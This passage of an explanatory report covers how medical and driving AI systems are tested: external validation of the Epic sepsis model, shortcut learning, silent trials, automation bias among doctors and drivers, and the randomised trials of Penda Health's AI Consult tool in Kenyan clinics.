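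Unlike that network, which was a research model, the Epic Sepsis Model was already in use at hundreds of American hospitals when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The model, sold by the records company Epic, uses each patient's electronic record to score their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

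At the alert level studied, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Because only 7% of the stays involved sepsis, just 12% of the alerts were correct, which is consistent with the formula above. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics, so it added little to what the staff had noticed.

Timing explains part of this. The first version's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, tested the model's early scores separately. Its AUC was 0.62 on scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and it did about as well as chance on scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.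 A developer who tests on stored records can easily miss this, because a complete record includes everything the doctors did once they knew the patient had sepsis.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. This accounts for some differences between hospitals, but different hospitals may now run different models under the same name, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about another.

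Most medical models have no reported external validation. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 10,462 algorithms in which fewer than 1% had one. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) reviewed 275 publications and found external and prospective validation still uncommon, even though its selection favoured papers on prospective trials and systems in use. Only 13 of the 275 recorded any effect on how staff worked.

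### Shortcuts, and models that only look alike

The pneumonia network is an example of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. If sick patients more often have their X-rays taken with a portable machine, the look of a portable X-ray predicts illness, and a network may learn it more easily than a faint shadow on a lung.

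Held-out data from the same source can't expose a shortcut that a model has learned, because the shortcut works there too. More data from that source doesn't help either. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on a kind of dataset common during the pandemic, in which the X-rays with and without Covid came from different collections. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images and about 0.70 on images from elsewhere. The networks had relied partly on text markers at the edges of the images and on how patients held their shoulders.

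External validation reveals a shortcut only if the pattern the shortcut relies on doesn't hold at the new site. A second hospital that also uses portable machines for its sickest patients would produce the same inflated score. Researchers can look for shortcuts more directly by covering parts of the image, or by checking whether a network can identify the hospital, as Zech and colleagues did.

Even without an obvious shortcut, models with the same test score may behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, and many different settings of them fit the training data equally well. The setting that training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts with.

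The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in those random numbers. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the spread was more than ten times as wide. Models that grade eye disease from retinal photographs also agreed on familiar cameras and differed more on a camera type missing from the training data.

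A hospital choosing between two such models by their test scores would be choosing at random. The hospital needs stress tests, which vary one condition at a time, such as the camera or the patient's age. The developer also has to repeat these tests after retraining, even with the same data and code, because the retrained model may have learned a different rule.

### From the simulator to the road

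A simulator can differ from the road in ways besides unrealistic traffic. Its images and laser readings may be too clean, and its physics may get friction or delays slightly wrong.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated and real-world tests of a self-driving car. They simulated many variations of a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, then staged some of the safe and some of the unsafe ones on a closed test track, using a real car with the same driving software. On the track, 62.5% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe.

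The simulator was therefore good at finding situations worth testing, which was its purpose in the study. A false warning only wastes some track time. The other 6.7% are more worrying, because an engineer relying on the simulator would have judged those situations safe. The experiment was small, so the true share could be much lower or higher. But a simulator that is wrong anywhere near that often cannot establish that a car meets the standard of 100 million miles without a death.

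Domain randomisation is a partial remedy used in robotics. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to one requested position after another. The simulator randomly varied the friction, weights, delays and other properties, so the control program had to work under many different conditions. The hand averaged about 43 turns in a row in simulation, out of a maximum of 50, and about 19 on the physical robot. A program trained without the random changes averaged about one on the physical robot.

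Randomising the simulation's properties closed much of the gap between simulated and real performance, but the real robot hand still did less than half as well as the simulated one. Engineers can also vary only the properties they think of.

### Testing at each site, then running in silence

If performance depends on the place, each place has to test the system before relying on it. A hospital can start by running a fixed version of the model on its own stored records from a recent, unselected group of patients, with healthy ones in their usual proportion. Reviewers who have not seen the model's output determine what condition, if any, each patient had. The hospital then calculates the model's sensitivity and the share of its alerts that were correct, both overall and by ward, scanner and patient group.

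The hospital also checks calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match how often the events happen. If only 5% of patients given a 20% risk fall ill, the hospital can rescale the risks or move the alert threshold. It then has to test the adjusted version on different records. Basu and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds on 710 messages and fixed them before using the 2,000 test messages.

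Even this takes many records when an illness is rare. If 2% of patients are ill, a hospital needs about 5,000 records to include 100 ill patients. If the model finds 90 of them, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. Small hospitals may have to pool records with similar hospitals, and so lose some of the local detail they wanted.

Stored records also flatter a model by being complete. A blood result filed under 8 a.m. may not have reached the computer until noon. Deng and colleagues point out that retrospective tests can't show whether a model's inputs will be available when staff need the prediction. For that, a hospital can run a silent trial, also called shadow testing, in which the system works on live cases while its output is hidden from those who decide. The usual steps are these:

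1. The team fixes the model, the alert threshold and the result it would accept.
2. Engineers connect the system to the live records and hide its output from everyone treating the patients.
3. The system makes each prediction at the moment it would in real use, and a log keeps the time, the inputs and anything missing.
4. Doctors treat patients as usual, and reviewers later establish the outcomes without seeing the predictions.
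5. The team compares the two, traces the errors to their causes, and repeats the trial on new patients after any repair.

In *The Silent Trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) described a silent trial of a model that used kidney ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by trapped urine, had an obstruction. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the share of obstructions on each side, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

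If the hospital had switched the model on after the first laboratory result, doctors would have received worthless predictions about which babies were in danger. As it was, the failure affected nobody's treatment, and the causes were fixable. This is only one case, but any hospital could have faults like these, and repeating the original laboratory test would have missed them.

Silent trials are slower and more expensive than tests on stored data, because a hospital has to approve the system, connect it and keep it running. A system that performs well during the trial can still get worse later. A few hundred patients are also too few to reveal a rare, catastrophic error. And because doctors don't see the output, the trial can't show whether they would act on it sensibly, or whether doing so would help.

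When carmakers run driving software in the background while a human drives, they can't observe the effects of the software's decisions. For example, the log may show that the software would have braked two seconds later than the driver did. Because the driver had already braked, engineers have to go back to a simulator to estimate what would have happened next.

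## Experiments with people who use or supervise the system

Silent trials do not test how people will respond to a system's output. Human supervision, the most often named safeguard, depends on that response. Researchers test it by comparing the decisions of people who use a system with those of people who work without it, or with the system's own answers.

### Patients with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford ran such an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

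Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of these controls used a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, at 47%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people did so in about 43%, with or without a chatbot. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

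The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop between the first two rows came largely from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the opening message left out necessary information in 16 of them. Only seven of those users supplied more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details that would have pointed to gallstones, and the model suggested indigestion.

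The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The drop between the second and third rows happened after the model had given a correct suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

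It would be unfair to call all this user error. Patients don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam while people using it scored below 20%. Exam questions contain the facts an expert has judged relevant and list the possible answers. The participants had to select the facts themselves and recognise the right answer among several plausible ones.

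Simulated patients were not much better at predicting the result. A language model played the patient in 300 conversations and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often people did.

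Simulations can reproduce some of the difficulty if their designers build it in. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) varied how a simulated patient talked while keeping the clinical facts the same. When the patient began with the telling details, the model diagnosed heart failure, but when the patient was vague, it asked generic questions and got the diagnosis wrong or incomplete. On 60 difficult cases with simulated patients, resident physicians got 48% right, nearly double the models' share. Designers still need to study real conversations to learn the ways in which patients are vague.

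### Whether newer models fix it

The Oxford experiment used three models from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, is the closest to a repeat. In it, 6,360 people used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. The trial is complete, but its registry entry gives no results.

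One of the Oxford researchers wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer chatbots suggest the same problems remain. One such study found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, but Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that its test forced the model to pick one of four options and didn't let it ask questions. Their own experiment tested five newer models on messages written in a patient's style but included no human users, so neither study can settle whether the problems remain when people use newer chatbots.

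There is better evidence that the design of the conversation matters. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 American adults who were preparing for a doctor's appointment. Everyone used the same Google model, but for some it had only minimal instructions, while for the rest it followed a set sequence that began by asking about symptoms and history.

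Clinicians who didn't know the study's design judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations and 50.6% of the others. Patients who had structured conversations were also more likely to feel prepared (73.8% against 57.0%). However, the study measured preparation rather than diagnosis, and it had no group without a chatbot. Clinicians' and patients' ratings were not significantly correlated, so patients' satisfaction is a poor substitute for expert review.

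People interviewed for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) valued a model that asked for context first, even when the questions delayed its answer by several turns.

Users with some medical knowledge can do far better than the Oxford participants. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The students probably knew which findings to mention to the model and could judge its answer, though the trial didn't test that explanation.

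### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A supervisor, unlike a patient, is there to notice when the system is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong, makes this harder. Researchers first described it in aviation.

In the best-known medical experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this experiment along with several later ones.

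| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment can't show how often this happens in hospitals, because the AI was fictitious, it made mistakes far more often than real products do, and no patient depended on the answer.

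Supervisors can also miss problems that an AI system fails to flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included a high share of AI errors. In another experiment, physicians did about as badly when the researchers attributed the same wrong advice to a human expert rather than an AI, so part of the problem is how people respond to advice in general.

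In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians had access to better answers than their own but mostly failed to benefit, and the trial didn't measure why.

Training doesn't reliably prevent people from accepting bad answers. Sánchez reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't rule out that the course helped somewhat.

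How much a model helps doctors depends on their experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 physicians five rare blood disease cases each. The model's suggestions helped the less experienced physicians but made no significant difference to specialists. When the model's list left out the correct diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve, and some got worse.

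### Whether citations and explanations help

If doctors could see why a system gave an answer, they might catch its errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a version of this idea with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered a question alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, a language model. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

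In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and apparent support was not randomly assigned. Physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read the sources more generously. Still, a citation that wrongly appears relevant seems to be worse than no citation.

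The overall benefit of this kind of help depends on how often the tool is better than the doctor. CORA was right and the physician wrong in 171 decisions, and the reverse was true in 48. If those numbers were swapped and physicians followed advice at the same rates, they would correct about 31 wrong answers and change about 61 right ones to wrong, and so become less accurate. The same could happen unnoticed at a hospital where a model performs much worse than in its laboratory test.

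*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation in a randomised experiment with 101 radiologists and 20 cases. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy.

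The explanations may not account for all of this gain, because asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its answers. It got 80% of the cases right when it gave its reasoning, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list and only the first item was counted. Among the cases where the three versions were all right or all wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. This is a strict comparison because it drops the cases where the formats differed most. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness.

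How often radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis matters more for supervision. When they saw step-by-step reasoning, they agreed with a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as when they saw little or no explanation (25% to 31%). When they saw the ranked list, they agreed with a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Radiologists made better decisions overall when they saw the reasoning, but there is little sign that it made them better at rejecting errors.

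### Drivers taking back control

A driver may have only a few seconds to respond to an automated system, less time than a doctor usually has. Some driving systems require the driver to keep watching the road, while others let the driver look away until the car asks for help. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control, most of them in simulators. The average was about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 85 metres. Drivers holding a phone or another device took longer. Drivers responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone.

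An average is a poor basis for a safety margin when response times vary widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers who were asked to take control when there was no emergency needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. A ten-second warning before the car handed over control would give most drivers enough time, but would be too short for some.

Drivers can take over from an automated car quickly and still drive poorly at first. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *Take Over!*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time acted sooner but generally drove worse. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over.

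Carmakers try to keep drivers ready by monitoring their eyes or hands and warning them when they stop paying attention. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested such warnings on a track, using real cars with a driving system that worked almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The warnings had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits beforehand. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

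Driver monitoring can detect when a driver is looking away from the road, as the test driver was before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but not when a driver sees the danger and waits for the car to brake.

### Why rare errors get past people

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Attention also fades with time. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour.

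Some of this is a reasonable response to experience. Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and a careful reviewer questions 90% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer will object correctly nine times and mistakenly about 200 times. These mistaken objections are like the false alarms on the hospital ward, and anyone who finds that 96% of their objections are wrong will start objecting less.

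As a system becomes more reliable, its supervisor can therefore become worse at spotting its errors. The combination may still be safer, because the errors become rarer faster than the supervisor gets worse at spotting them. In the luggage experiment, the tools became 50 times rarer and the share of them that people missed rose about fourfold.

The supervisor also needs a way to tell when the system is wrong. A radiologist can check a system's mark on a scan by looking at that spot. Checking a fluent paragraph that proposes a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making the diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests this may be why language models have helped doctors less than image tools. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an output is harder to check. If a doctor knows the patient only through the AI's summary, an omission in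 the summary undermines both the AI's diagnosis and the doctor's check of it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables a system and its safeguard together.

People in these experiments caught a far smaller share of errors than the safeguards in the earlier pedestrian example, which were assumed to catch 999 of every 1,000 misses. Chanda's physicians resisted CORA's wrong answer in 31 of 48 cases in which they had already found the right answer themselves. A check that catches two thirds of errors cuts the harm to a third, which is useful but can't make up for a system that fails a thousand times too often. In practice, physicians could catch a smaller share because real errors are rarer than in experiments, or a larger share because real patients are at stake.

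### Skills that people stop using

Supervisors may also lose the ability to do the work themselves. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies at four Polish centres, using a camera to search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

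This was an observational study, so the AI may not be the cause. Sánchez points out that the mix of patients could have changed, or the season could have affected the results. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss would last. But if the effect is real, it matters for any plan that relies on doctors to carry on when the AI is switched off. Hospitals could check for the effect by still doing some procedures without the AI and tracking the results.

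### Designs that improve supervision

One approach is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several versions of this with volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, and others had to wait or ask for it. These volunteers followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw a suggestion with an explanation straight away. They also liked the designs less, which may be why few products work this way. The physicians in Chanda's study also answered first, but since all of them did, the study doesn't show how much the order helped.

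A system can also help earlier, while the doctor is still gathering information. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests questions, examinations and diagnoses. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. The doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

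When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison shows that doctors who agree with a wrong answer aren't always deferring to the assistant, because some cases mislead both. The results probably favor the assistant, since the unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

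Another remedy is to show supervisors errors more often. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the luggage scans that security staff see, which keeps staff in practice and measures how many threats they miss. A hospital could do the same with old scans and suggestions known to be wrong, provided none of them could affect a patient's care. Sánchez also proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with a system. Nobody has yet shown that this rate predicts harm, and a rate near zero could mean either that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

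The experiments support giving drivers longer warnings that use sound or vibration, and having the car slow down or stop safely if nobody responds. In medicine, how a clinic introduces a tool may matter as much as the tool's screen design, as it did in Kenyan clinics where staff at first did not act on many of a language model's warnings.

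## Trials in working clinics

Most of the experiments on supervision used written cases, simulators or stored images, so nobody's health depended on the answers. A randomised trial in routine care measures what happens to real patients when staff work at their usual pace, with slow computers and patients waiting, and some of them ignore the tool. The tool is assigned at random, so the groups with and without it should be alike in everything else, including things nobody recorded. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the tool is probably the reason.

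Researchers testing an AI tool in clinics have to count the people who are assigned to use it but ignore it. An intention-to-treat analysis does this by comparing everyone assigned to the tool with everyone assigned to work without it. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, discusses a trial of an AI stethoscope that doctors seldom used. Patients examined with it had nearly twice as many diagnoses of heart valve disease as apparently similar patients in the control group. But the doctors chose whom to examine with it, and may have picked patients they already suspected of having heart trouble, so this comparison loses the benefit of randomisation.

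### A first version and its errors

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship rather than a medical degree. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that sends the officer's notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns its comments on the diagnosis and treatment. In the first version, the officer had to click a button to request comments.

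*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team first audited 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), with major concerns in 37 and minor ones in 78. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 random cases would be only about 1 in 3,000, so the two teams probably applied different standards.

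Some of the model's errors involved details specific to Kenya. It interpreted "FGC", a Kenyan abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the officer's final notes, while officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. The two rates aren't quite comparable, so the gap may not reflect automation bias. When the researchers rechecked the major cases, most turned out to be omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. An officer can follow that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually requires a change.

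The officers' own first drafts raised safety concerns in 37% of the records, so errors were already common without the tool. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice. However, the review had no control group, so it could not show whether the tool left patients better or worse off overall.

### Forty thousand visits with a redesigned tool

In the second version, introduced in January 2025, the model checks the notes in the background as the officer works. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers advice, and a red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can disregard it.

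Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
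| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These figures come from the main period of the study. In the month before it, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. The tool ran silently for the control group, so Penda could see which alerts those officers would have received. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts made almost no difference. Penda then sped up the software, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed officers how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

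The improvement took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths, one in each group. In the control group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the tool had raised several red alerts that were hidden from staff. In the other group, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died. The tool had recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not yet appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new risk.

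About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they weren't feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

### The 2026 trial

The next study was designed to measure patients' outcomes properly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version of AI Consult. If the trial had randomised patients instead, each officer would have switched between the two conditions and applied anything they learned from the tool to patients in both.

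The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with only about 1% of them. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then judged the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

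Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is therefore that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the data are also compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the range is from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

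### Why the two results point in opposite directions

The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted ratio favours the tool. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the uneven distribution of patients may be the reason. They randomised officers, so the groups could have very different numbers of patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585.

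Suppose, with invented figures, that one clinic has sicker patients than another, and that the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at both.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics together | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

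The tool helps at each clinic but looks harmful when the clinics are combined, because most of its patients came from the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within each clinic. In the real trial, the tool had an estimated benefit at 14 of the 16 clinics. Each clinic had few failures, and the statistical model pulls the estimates towards each other, so these results are not 14 separate confirmations.

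The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it doesn't prove a benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 patients, more than four times as many. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, estimated that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

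The comparison may also understate the tool's effect. Penda had offered the first version at all its clinics, and the earlier study of the second version ended only four days before the trial began, so many officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult already. In the earlier study, officers with the tool triggered fewer red alerts on their first attempt over the weeks, so they may have retained some of what they learned.

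### Better notes, same outcomes

The tool did change what officers wrote. The physicians reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, while the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. These improvements could occur without a visible effect on patients' health for several reasons.

Most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, because many of their conditions clear up by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, a co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The earlier Kenyan study shows that treatment errors can be common even when most patients recover. Its figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the control group's visits, yet only about one in 23 of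 the patients reached by phone said they weren't better a week later.

Two weeks is also a short time in which to judge a patient's outcome. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until AI Consult prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Finding it may matter a great deal to the boy, but a missed defect could easily go unnoticed for 14 days and never count as a treatment failure.

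Outcomes that depend on patients' behaviour can make bad care look better than good care. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic and gone elsewhere when they didn't get one.

A less favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a reviewer who sees only the notes can't tell what the officer failed to ask. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this possibility at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined patients and drafted a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patients, and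 later rated the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which.

Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. The workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

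The Nigerian study makes expert ratings of notes, including the Kenyan ratings, weaker evidence of better care than they appear to be. It doesn't show that AI Consult improved only the notes, because the Nigerian workers had less training than Kenyan clinical officers and used a different tool, and the study measured plans rather than health.

### What a trial without serious harm can't rule out

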